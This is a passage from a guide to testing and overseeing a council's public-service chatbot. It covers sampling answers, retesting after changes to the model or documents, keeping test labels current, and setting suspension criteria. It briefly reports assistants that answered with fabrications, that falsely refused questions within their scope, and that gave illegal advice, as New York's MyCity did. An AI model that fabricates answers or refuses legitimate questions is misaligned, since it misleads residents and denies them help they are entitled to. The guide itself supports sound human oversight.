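- If a page has the answer, the fault lies in the search, the scope gate or the model.
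- If the question concerns another service, the reply needs a better referral.

The council should also check a random sample of answers against its pages, because reviewing refusals alone will miss the questions the assistant answered with a fabrication. The same sample would show what share of questions are out of scope, a figure that was only assumed in the calculation above. Transcripts may contain personal details even if the council, like Alaska's courts, asks users not to give any, so it has to balance privacy against the need to keep evidence for complaints.

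### When to test again, and when to stop

The assistant's behaviour can change even if the council does nothing. Tom Martin, who developed AVA, expects it to need regular checks as suppliers release new models and retire old ones. The council should rerun its tests before it accepts a new model, and after any change to the instructions, the search or the documents. It should ask each question several times, because MyCity refused a question about business waste and then answered it in detail when the auditors asked again.

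Changes to the documents also affect the test. Once the fee schedule is in the knowledge base, the refund question is in scope, and abstaining, which used to be correct, becomes a false refusal. If nobody updates the label, the test will count the right answer as an error. When the council deletes a page, questions that only that page answered go out of scope, and the old labels will count correct abstentions as errors.

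The council should decide before launch what result would make it suspend the assistant, and who has the authority to do so. It might withdraw answers about a subject as soon as staff confirm a harmful error, and restore them only after the assistant passes a new test. New York kept its chatbot online for about 22 months after the first reports of illegal advice, and removed it when a new mayor was looking for savings.
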